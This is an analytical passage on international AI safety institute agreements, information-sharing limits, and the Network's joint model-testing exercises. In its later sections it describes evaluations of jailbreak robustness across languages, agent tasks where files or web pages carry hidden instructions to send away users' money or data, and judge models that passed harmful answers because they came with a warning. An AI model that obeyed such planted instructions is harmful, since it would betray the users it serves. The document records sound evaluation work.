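Only three of the published texts say much about the terms of cooperation. The table compares them.

| Clause | Australia–Canada, March 2026 | UK–Norway, November 2026 | US–UK technology deal, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Information sharing | Permitted within domestic law, but not for classified material | Best practice and knowledge of capabilities and risks | No general rule for the institutes |
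| Passing information to third parties | Confidential by default, with notice before a permitted disclosure | No clause | No clause |
| Money | Each side bears its own costs | Subject to available resources | No commitment to spend |
| Disputes | Consultation between the two sides | No clause | No clause |
| Exit | At least six months' notice | No clause | A date agreed by both, or 180 days after notice |

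The Japanese agreement has the same terms as the British one on legal force, money and exit. The material governments have released on the other agreements adds little. The British and American institutes share information subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. The British–Singaporean memorandum includes frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property, but the press release does not describe them. The two British–Canadian statements contain no clauses on legal status, disputes or exit.

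These terms would not resolve a jurisdictional conflict. Australia and Canada agreed to settle disputes about their memorandum by consultation, without going to courts, tribunals or third parties. But the memorandum gives neither country a right to test a model or see a result, so a dispute about access would not concern the memorandum's meaning. The other agreements give no such right either. Institutes that depend on developers' goodwill cannot promise each other access to a company's model.

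The partners have also not agreed on mutual recognition, which would oblige each to accept the other's test results. The renewed British–Canadian partnership comes closest, as the two governments hope that compatible standards will lead to "recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices. Recognising that a company follows good practice is much easier than accepting a foreign institute's assessment of its model.

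The financial terms do not reduce uneven participation. Australia and Canada ruled out funding each other under their memorandum, and Norway and the United Kingdom will do only what their resources allow. An institute with few staff can thus sign the same text as a large one and get much less from it. The 2024 British–Canadian partnership is an exception, because the British institute promised to share with its Canadian counterpart its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a public computing facility, for their joint research. An earlier memorandum between the two countries' ministries, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), carried no financial obligations.

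The notice periods matter less than they appear to, because none of these texts is binding and a government that has lost interest can stop sharing information without giving notice.

### Passing information from a pair to the Network

A hub helps its partners most when it can pass on what it learns, but confidentiality terms like those in the Australia–Canada memorandum can restrict this. Each side is expected to keep confidential whatever the other provides, including in conversation, unless domestic law or policy requires otherwise or the two have made a separate arrangement. Before disclosing material under these exceptions, the recipient will try to give the provider reasonable notice, and it will tell whoever receives the material that it is confidential. Confidentiality does not apply if the provider agrees in writing to disclosure, or if the recipient already had the information,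 found it out independently or could have read it in public.

Suppose Australian testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards and tell the Canadian institute, which then wants to warn the Koreans. The Canadian institute can ask the Australians for written consent, repeat the test and share its own result, or say nothing. Repeating the test would duplicate work because of a confidentiality rule. If the Australians had classified the finding, the memorandum would not have authorised them to share it with Canada at all.

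A developer may also have a say in what is disclosed. The British and American institutes agreed to share information only as their contracts allow, and those contracts presumably include the terms on which companies give them access to models. The more permissions a report needs, the less likely it is to get them all. If a report for the Network draws on material from five sources, and each independently agrees to disclosure nine times out of ten, all five will agree only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). When a source refuses, the institute may cut the report down to what nobody objects to.

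Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asked what the two best-informed institutes should share with the Network. She thought sharing would serve their own interests. If institutes agree on methods and standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to countries with weak rules. Openness may also make other members more willing to cooperate. Partners who see research agendas and early results can contribute new work without duplicating what has already been done.

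She also identified two main risks. The first is that companies will stop trusting an institute that handles their secrets carelessly. They could then withhold information, and an institute with no legal powers could not force them to share it. The second is that information will leak, which becomes more likely as more people hold it. Even information from safety research could help a rival state or a criminal, because testers often have to develop techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. A leaked test result could also point a competitor towards a line of research it had not considered.

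She proposes a red-amber-green check that sorts information that would be useful to share into three categories. An institute asks whether the information may be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, it should share the information with the Network. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the information from the Network for now, though it might give it to a trusted ally. It should decide everything else case by case.

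| Thurnherr's category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons in running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the Network by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research results, detailed test methods, capability forecasts, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Do not share with the Network by default; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

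This is a sensible starting point, and it matches the division that treaty theory suggests, with common terms for methods and tailored ones for secrets. But the check doesn't account for the size of the benefit. Once the answer to either question is yes, it makes no difference whether the information would save another institute an afternoon or warn ten governments of a serious danger. A finding about a dangerous ability is also most useful to other countries before a model's release, when they can still prepare, but that is when Thurnherr would share it only bilaterally. Her categories also start from British and American interests, and a country where millions of people will use the model might draw the line elsewhere.

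Thurnherr recommended that institutes divide information more finely, which would reduce some of these difficulties. A full report of a break-in at an AI company could help other intruders, but a short notice that one had occurred might not, and she accepted that institutes could perhaps share less detailed reports. She also expected her categories to change if institutes gained the power to demand information from companies, or if the Network took a different form.

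A secretariat could easily share the "No Brainers", which members can already send to one another. Sharing the "High Trust" material would carry both of Thurnherr's risks, because developers would have to trust another office and more people would hold the secrets. The secretariat might still earn that trust if all the members and the main developers accepted common rules on who may see what. Those rules could bring much of the benefit even without a secretariat, because a hub would no longer have to compare the terms of several agreements before passing information on.

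Sharing too freely also has drawbacks. Thurnherr warned of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and so makes the same mistakes. Some barriers between pairs of institutes may therefore preserve useful independence, though nobody seems to have designed the confidentiality clauses for that purpose.

### Sensitive reports and Five Eyes

In October 2026, the British and Canadian governments agreed to improve their sharing arrangements, in part by using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its cyber security agencies had issued a rare joint warning about AI on 22 June 2026, as Mishcon de Reya noted in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). In that warning, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published as *Five Eyes cyber security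 agencies statement on the AI shift*, the agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent".

The choice is practical because Five Eyes members already have secure systems and cleared staff, so their institutes need not develop their own. It also means the partnership is not strictly bilateral, because it relies on an alliance of five countries.

Four of the Network's ten founding members belong to Five Eyes, and the other six are the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If British and Canadian testers found a serious flaw in a widely used model and reported it through the alliance, American and Australian officials could learn of it the same way, while the other six founders would have to wait for someone to decide to tell them. The published statement does not prevent this, but the decision would probably involve security agencies as well as institutes,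 and so take longer.

Countries outside the Five Eyes alliance can also make arrangements. Norway and the United Kingdom plan to share good practice on AI and cyber security through the British National Cyber Security Centre and its Norwegian counterpart. This gives Norway, which was not a founding member of the Network, a link that some founders may lack. Such differences in access would make participation uneven, but they would result more from old security ties than from the use of bilateral agreements. A secretariat that answered to all ten founders would not remove them, because Five Eyes governments would have to trust its staff with material that they do not currently show to six of those founders.

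For less sensitive work, bilateral agreements and the Network seem to support each other. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said its agreement with Canada grew out of work on AI-generated content that the two countries had led within the Network, though the memorandum does not mention the Network. A bilateral partnership also seems to have led to work with a third country. The British and Canadian governments used their 2024 partnership to announce research with the American institute on protecting the social systems in which people use AI.

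### Whether the partners kept their promises

Few of the promises are specific enough for an outsider to check. One that is comes from the British and American institutes, which agreed to test a public model together. Australia and Canada also set deadlines that an outsider could check, giving themselves 30 days to appoint contacts and 180 days, or until about the start of September 2026, to agree on a workplan. Most of the other promises are to explore something, facilitate it or stay in touch, which a few meetings would satisfy.

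Later statements only hint at what the institutes did. In December 2025, the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) reported that the two countries' institutes would "continue to collaborate", without describing their work so far. The two governments had promised in 2024 to put measures in place for secondments, and in October 2026 they promised to explore staff exchanges. The secondments may never have taken place, or they may have ended and the governments wanted new ones. A lack of public statements is just as hard to interpret, because two institutes could share confidential findings every week without leaving a public trace. Joint tests reveal more, since institutes usually publish something about the model, their methods and where their results differed.

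## Which countries are linked, and which are left out

Governments publish little about what they do under their agreements, but they usually announce the agreements themselves, so outsiders can at least count who has a partner. The British institute lists the same ten members of the Network that launched it in 2024 (UK AISI, 2026). Those ten members form 45 possible pairs, and at least nine of the pairs (20%) had a public agreement by 4 December 2026.

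Two countries count as linked here if their governments or institutes have signed or jointly announced a text that covers AI safety cooperation or gives their institutes joint work. A single clause in a wider technology deal is enough. Meetings and dialogues do not count, nor do digital partnerships that give the institutes no joint work. A renewed agreement counts once.

| Member | Agreements with other members | Number | Looser links |
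|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | United States, Canada and Singapore (2024), Australia (2026) | 4 | Partnership with France, according to CSIS |
| United States | United Kingdom (2024), Japan and South Korea (2025) | 3 | Technical dialogue with the EU |
| Canada | United Kingdom (2024), Australia and South Korea (2026) | 3 | None found |
| Australia | Canada and United Kingdom (2026) | 2 | None found |
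| South Korea | United States (2025), Canada (2026) | 2 | Workshop with Japan |
| Singapore | United Kingdom and EU (2024) | 2 | Testing challenge with Japan |
| European Union | Singapore (2024) | 1 | Technical dialogue with the United States |
| Japan | United States (2025) | 1 | Workshop with South Korea |
| France | None found | 0 | Partnership with the United Kingdom, according to CSIS |
| Kenya | None found | 0 | Government partnerships with the United States and the United Kingdom |

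Nine is a minimum because some agreements may be unpublished, and the search, which ended on 4 December 2026, was much less thorough for the EU, France, Singapore and Australia than for the United Kingdom and Japan. "None found" is therefore weak evidence that France has no agreements, and the British lead may partly reflect where the search was concentrated. A looser counting rule would add the British–French partnership, which only CSIS's list supports, and the EU–US dialogue, raising the total to eleven pairs, or 24%.

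### Hubs and chains

The United Kingdom or the United States is a party to six of the nine agreements. The network matches neither the full web nor the star of the connections model. A star of ten members would also have nine agreements, but its hub would be a party to all of them. In the actual network, the United Kingdom is a party to four, and two members have no agreements.

The other eight members can all reach one another through chains of agreements. Of the 28 pairs they form, nine have a direct agreement and ten are linked through one shared partner. Another seven pairs are linked through two intermediaries, and two pairs through three. The United Kingdom is the only shared partner for four of the ten pairs linked that way: the United States and Singapore, the United States and Australia, Canada and Singapore, and Singapore and Australia. If the United Kingdom's agreements do not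 let it pass information on, those four pairs lose their shortest route.

The EU is the furthest from the two East Asian institutes. A finding that travelled only along agreements would go from the AI Office to Singapore, then London, then Washington, then Tokyo. With δ = 0.5, as used earlier, a contact four steps away is worth one eighth as much as a direct one, even if every institute along the way agrees to pass the information on.

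However, institutes can talk without an agreement. The Japanese institute has an agreement with only one other member, but J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists exchanges of views with eight of the other nine. The exception is Singapore, but Japan joined its red-teaming challenge, a contest in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some of these contacts probably came through the Network, because a July 2026 slide presentation by J-AISI (2026) lists bilateral meetings, technical workshops and directors' meetings among the Network's activities.

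Thirty researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes met on 8 and 9 October 2026 for their first joint technical workshop, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026). The Japanese participants explained a project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japanese, and the Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. They also discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. The announcement mentioned no signed agreement and no plan for joint work.

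J-AISI (2025) noted in January 2025 that South Korea's institute aimed to become a hub for Asia, but both of the institute's known agreements are with North American governments or institutes. It did not hold its first technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart until almost two years after it opened.

When the United States signed its technology deal with Japan in October 2025, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said that the country rejected "global governance of AI innovation" and sought bilateral agreements instead, the American Institute of Physics reported. The White House described the deals with Japan and South Korea as "refocusing" partnerships between the institutes, so some cooperation probably existed before either deal. The United States has nevertheless stayed in the Network, which suggests that it objects more to common rules than to common technical work.

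### Kenya's position

Kenya is the only African member of the Network. A brief search found no agreement between a Kenyan body and another member's institute, though one may exist. Kenya has two government-level partnerships, which both cover much more than AI testing.

In Nairobi in April 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a digital partnership with Kenya. It covers digital trade, investment, data flows and privacy, and The Star's *Kenya, US announce joint digital partnership* (2024) called it the first between the United States and an African country. The article also said the agreement would establish "the AI Safety Institute, led by President Joe Biden". This is probably a garbled reference to the American institute, which already existed, so it is poor evidence that the two governments planned one in Kenya.

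Kenya's partnership with the United Kingdom is closer to the institutes' work. In *Kenya-UK partnership on emerging technologies*, ACTS, a research centre in Nairobi, expected the two countries to work together on AI standards and on a definition of AI safety suited to Kenya and its region. That could help Kenya influence what other countries choose to test. But an expectation of future work does not give a Kenyan team any results or methods from the British institute.

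Kenya may not have an institute that could sign an agreement. Its Special Envoy for Technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the Network's launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya could also have technical staff at home, but none of the public material on its two partnerships describes a Kenyan team that tests frontier models. Without such a team, an agreement on testing would have little effect.

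### Money, staff and access to models

The best-known comparison of the British and American institutes' budgets is misleading because the British figure may cover several years. A New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express in May 2026, put government backing for the British institute at £360 million, or about $480 million, and funding for the American centre at about $10 million "this year". The British sum is about 48 times the American one, but the article didn't give the period it covers.

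The British institute has much more funding than the American one on any plausible reading, but the difference is probably much smaller than the headline figures imply. At CFG's 2024 figure of about £50 million a year, £360 million would last just over seven years. That would give the British institute roughly $67 million a year, nearly seven times the American figure. If the money had to last ten years, the institute would still have almost five times as much.

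Staff numbers are also uncertain. J-AISI's status report gives about 200 for the British institute, while The Indian Express gave roughly 100, and the two may have counted different groups. J-AISI dated only its own figure, about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. Its figure of about 60 for the AI Office may be out of date, because it had already reported that number in January 2025.

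| Institute | Approximate staff | Agreements with members | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100 or 200 | 4 | Yes, through voluntary agreements with developers |
| United States | 60 | 3 | Yes, through agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | 60 | 1 | Not reported, but the AI Act requires developers to supply documentation |
| Japan | 30 | 1 | Not mentioned in the summaries of its agreements with developers |

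Differences in funding do not explain which institutes get to test models. Most of the leading developers are American, which probably helps the American centre more than a larger budget would. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. That month the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing in classified settings. It can also draw on experts from other government agencies, so its budget understates US spending on testing.

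The Japanese institute has also signed memoranda directly with developers, first with Anthropic in October 2025 and then with OpenAI in May 2026. J-AISI's summaries, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) and *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), describe exchanges of information, views and good practice on evaluation, but neither mentions access to a model. The Korean institute agreed with OpenAI in June 2026 to work on an evaluation framework and exchange technical information, including on assessments that suit the Korean language and society.

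The Korea Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier signed agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The company therefore has at least four agreements with institutes in the Network, as many as the British institute has with other members. Two institutes that have no agreement with each other can both have agreements with the same developer, but the developer decides what to tell each of them for its own reasons.

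An agreement with a hub does not seem to give an institute access to models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The Indian Express reported. Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea had agreements with the United Kingdom or the United States by then. Their institutes may have learned something from the British findings, which came out six days after the announcement, but they could not run their own tests on the model.

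### Countries outside the Network

The Network's membership has not grown as fast as the number of institutes. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, counted India, Germany, Brazil and Israel among a second wave of countries setting them up. Brazil announced an institute concerned with environmental uses of AI. The Indian Express listed India and China among the countries that had formed institutes similar to Britain's. Its list omits South Korea, which has an institute, so a country's absence from the list does not show that it lacks one.

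India has been close to the Network without joining it. The members held their fifth meeting there in February 2026, alongside the AI summit India hosted, according to J-AISI's status report. The Indian government also has links with Japan, mostly concerning industry. Jiji Press' *Japan, India to Sign MOU on AI Cooperation* reported in February that the two governments would sign a memorandum on supporting each other's AI companies and on internships. In July they widened their cooperation to include governance, infrastructure and model development, with a plan to invite 500 Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030, according to ANI's *India and Japan Deepen AI Cooperation Across the Full Tech Stack* (2026). They also promised a "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI ecosystem, but that promise is not an agreement between institutes on testing.

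China has never belonged to the Network, and its most important new link is with the American government. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

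This link is bilateral, but it is between governments, and the announcement gives the institutes no role. It connects the United States and China, the two countries that dominate AI development, which the Network does not. A secretariat serving the ten members would have filled that gap only if the members had also agreed to admit China. However, a Chinese warning sent through the channel would reach Washington first, and the other nine members would depend on American officials to pass it on.

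Some countries without their own seat in the Network are still linked to it or its members. Germany belongs to the EU, which has a seat, and agreed in October 2026 to start a high-level dialogue on AI with Japan (News On Japan, *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*). Norway belongs to neither the EU nor the Network, and its link is the statement of intent it made with the United Kingdom in November 2026. Counting only the 45 possible pairs of members leaves out that agreement and so understates the British institute's reach. Malaysia and Malta also have no seat of their own, but J-AISI listed both among the countries with which it exchanged views.

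### Do pairs favour the strong?

Participation is uneven. One explanation is that governments choose partners that are already strong, so bilateral agreements leave weak countries further behind. Another is that countries differ so much in money, skill and access to developers that participation would be uneven under any form of coordination. Both could be true, but they would lead to different remedies.

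The British institute has the most staff and the most known agreements, which fits the idea that strength attracts partners. After it tested Mythos, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries were "extremely interested in working with us", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She had an interest in saying so, but partners have also publicly supported British-led work, in some cases with money. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) describes the British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The Australian institute and a Canadian research body support the fund, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight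 countries.

Australia and Canada do not fit this explanation well, because both found partners before they had a working institute. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. An Australian researcher who helped organise the visit told the New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. Countries therefore sometimes form links before they have capacity, and those links may help them build it. However, both countries are rich, and the British government could reasonably expect them to have competent institutes soon.

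The agreements follow old alliances more closely than they follow staff numbers. The American centre and the EU AI Office have about the same reported number of staff, but the American centre has three known agreements and the EU AI Office has one. The table divides the nine agreements by whether the partners belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

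| Type of pair | Possible pairs | Pairs with an agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Five Eyes | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| One in Five Eyes | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Neither in Five Eyes | 15 | 1 | 7% |

The two Five Eyes pairs without a known agreement are the United States with Canada and the United States with Australia. These pairs may have less need of one. The table probably exaggerates the difference, since agreements between English-speaking governments are easier to find, and undiscovered agreements among the other six members would raise the lowest figure. However, those six would need nine more agreements among themselves to match the Five Eyes share. Trust, a common language and wealth occur together in this group, so the count cannot show which of them matters most.

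The institutes' unequal capacity has causes inside each country. J-AISI complained in its status report of a shortage of AI specialists and limits on what it could offer civil servants. The British institute could pay up to £145,000 a year, but many of its staff had still given up packages worth millions at AI companies. Bilateral agreements did not cause these difficulties or the earlier gap in budgets, and a secretariat could not remove either without money for national institutes.

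Kore and Dhawan similarly warn that poorer countries' institutes may become token members if they lack funding and technical skill. Kenya's position is consistent with that warning. It has been in the Network from the start despite having no known agreements, but membership has not given it the resources of the larger members.

The count is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which only established institutes find partners. It gives some support to the second, because large differences in money and access existed before most of the agreements. It cannot show whether the agreements have since widened those differences, which would require following institutes over time. If Australia's institute gains methods, staff or access to models faster than similar institutes with fewer partners, its agreements may be part of the reason. Kenya, by contrast, has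 a seat in the multilateral Network but no known bilateral agreement. If the multilateral form itself evens out participation, Kenya should have a substantial part in the Network's joint tests.

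## What joint testing exercises found

Kenya took part in at least two of the three joint testing exercises that the Network has published. Its staff marked answers in Kiswahili in both and wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the later one. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Through its membership of the Network, Kenya shared in the work and the credit, but it apparently did not gain the means to repeat the tests alone.

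In a joint testing exercise, several institutes test the same model by an agreed method and compare their results. This comes close to controlled evidence about coordination because the model stays the same, so any difference in scores must come from chance or from how the institutes tested it. But there is no comparison group, since nobody has run the same exercise with a secretariat or with institutes that had never consulted each other. The participants also volunteered and wrote the reports themselves.

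| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages |
| February 2025, cyber security | United Kingdom | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 prompts, ten attempts at each |
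| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Singapore | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025, cyber security | United Kingdom | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each |

### Two unreleased models tested by a pair

The Network reported no pre-deployment access in any of these exercises. The British and American institutes did have such access when they worked as a pair, and in late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyber-attack and software development, and also tried to get round Claude's safeguards. Later models have since overtaken both, so these tests are now mainly of interest as an example of how two institutes can work together.

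The two institutes ran separate tests on the same subject, which they had planned to complement each other. This arrangement lets each institute keep sensitive test material to itself, but it makes the scores hard to compare. If two institutes give a model different tasks and get different scores, one set of tasks may be harder, or one team may be better at getting the model to perform. To tell these explanations apart, both institutes have to run the same test.

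The Network's pilot did this with a model that anyone could download. It also seems to have fulfilled the promise the British and American institutes made in April 2024 to test a publicly accessible model together, though Singapore also took part.

### How one model got three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, and their experts met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on three benchmarks (standard sets of questions). GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that its passages do not answer, to see whether the model will make something up. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too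 easy for the model, but they wanted to learn about the testing process, not about Llama.

All three teams gave the model eight solved examples before each maths problem and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% at the American institute and 89.9% at the Singaporean one.

To find out why, the teams exchanged code and logs of the model's output, and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on answer length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never states its answer. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. For example, a program that expects "1200" could mark "$1,200" as wrong. With these settings corrected, the model's score in Singapore rose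 to 96.2%.

| Institute | Maths, first score (%) | Maths, final score (%) | Reading comprehension (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |

GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems. If the institutes used all of them, the 6.3-point rise means about 83 more answers counted as correct, though the model had not changed. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. If the margins in the table are standard errors and the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.8. The remaining gap is about twice that, so a small difference in method may remain.

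The teams deliberately used different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning, but Singapore added four solved examples. The benchmark's score, F1, combines precision P (how much of what the model gave was right) and recall R (how much of the right answer it gave) as 2PR/(P + R). The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British score.

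The American score is closer to what the model can do with a carefully written prompt, and the British score is closer to what it does with a casual one. Neither score was a mistake, so the institutes reported a range of scores across prompting strategies. A regulator would find such a range awkward. If a rule applied to any model scoring above 80, Llama would be covered according to the American test but not the other two. To recognize each other's results, governments would first have to agree on how much effort testers should put into prompting.

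The pilot also shows why an institute would want a partner. Singapore's first score was plausible, and without the other two its team might have had no reason to doubt it. A six-point error does little harm on school maths, but it could matter in a test of whether a model can help with a cyber-attack. National measurement laboratories guard against such errors with "key comparisons", in which several laboratories measure the same thing.

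### Ten languages and a second marker

By February 2025 the institutes had applied one lesson from the pilot. For the cyber security tests, they agreed on all the prompts beforehand and ran everything in Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review but gives no figure for the time saved.

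Most of the exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes divided the work. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages and wrote the marking guide. Japan translated one of the three datasets into ten languages. Native speakers at the institutes translated prompts or checked machine translations, and each team marked the answers in one to three languages. A third language model, called the judge, also marked all the answers so that the institutes could learn whether software can replace human markers.

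The human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which, so readers cannot use the scores to choose between them. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and, in most languages, strongest against requests to violate intellectual property.

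A model may fail to do harm in a language simply because it writes the language badly, so that last result needs careful interpretation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, in English and five other languages. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not do the same in Yoruba because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all, so the researchers dropped the copyright prompts from their results. The Network used different prompts, but the same problem may explain some of its models' apparent strength.

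The judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. These disagreements usually arose when a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

The Japanese team's detailed figures show that a judge can agree with human markers on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones. The team's markers found 81 of one model's 400 answers on one dataset unacceptable. The judge caught 41 of these, passed the other 40 and did not wrongly reject any acceptable answers. It therefore disagreed with the humans about acceptability in only 10% of cases, but missed half of the unacceptable answers. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that about 10% of answers were unacceptable, while the humans put it at 20%. For the other model,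 the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. The human markers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have brought their marks closer to the judge's, so the true disagreement could be larger.

Human markers also disagreed among themselves. In one case the French and English versions of an answer had similar content, but only the French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to be of practical use to a wrongdoer. Still, over 80% of the differences between English verdicts and those in other languages came from differences in what the models wrote.

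The Canadian team found that the correct mark can depend on the marker's country. It assessed the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, so the request did not violate copyright there. A single central rule would have made the marks agree, but the Canadian mark would have been wrong. Some differences between institutes are therefore worth keeping, provided each institute explains its marks.

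### Agents with tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out using tools such as email or a web browser. The participants' paper, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by the United Kingdom on cyber security.

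Singapore tested two agents on 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with hidden instructions to send away the user's money or data. A third group was vague enough for a careless agent to cause harm. The tools were simulated. One agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. Both rates were far below those in the February exercise, but the models and tasks were also different.

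The pass rate depends on an agent's ability to use its tools as well as on its safety. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent did not manage to use its tools. Chance also affects the pass rate, since the reported results come from a single run. For a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04, or four percentage points. If two languages are treated as separate samples, their pass rates would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

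The Network corrected two weaknesses of the February exercise by using two judges instead of one and keeping their verdicts off the main sheet that human markers filled in. The judges disagreed with the human markers more often than in February, one on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In most categories, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The increase in disagreement may come partly from the new marking procedure and partly from the difficulty of judging a long series of actions instead of one answer.

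In the cyber security strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia examined which settings change an agent's score on two benchmarks of hacking puzzles, Cybench and the easier Intercode. Each ran the agents with the same basic settings, then varied some of them. Two of the settings, the length limit and the wording of prompts, had mattered in the pilot.

| What the institutes changed | Effect on the agents' success |
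|---|---|
| Benchmark | Largest effect: about 68% and 57% on Intercode, 11% and 8% on Cybench |
| Temperature (how random the model's choices are) | Higher values lowered one agent's score but not the other's |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect; the agents found ways round it |
| Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens | Almost none |

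The length limit had distorted scores in the pilot but hardly mattered here, because both agents stopped gaining from extra tokens before they reached one million. A limit presumably affects the result only when it stops a model that would otherwise succeed. Institutes therefore need to find out which settings constrain the model they are testing, but they don't need to match every setting.

The effect of temperature differed between models, which makes it hard to generalise from a few of them. On Intercode, one agent's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The second agent's score was steadier, probably because its other settings already restricted unusual choices. In the fraud strand, South Korea's institute varied the temperature of a third model in 11 steps and found no significant effect.

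### Replication, repetition and faulty tasks

Most of the repetition in these exercises was useful because the institutes planned it as a check. In February 2025, Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. In July, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English answers.

Repeating a test at another institute can also expose faults that repeating it at the same one would miss. In the July cyber security tests, the uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so the next five added little. Extra attempts reduce random error, but they would not have exposed Singapore's fault in the pilot, which would have lowered the score every time. A second team with different code could expose it. A third or fourth team probably adds less, unless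 it brings something new such as a language or a legal perspective.

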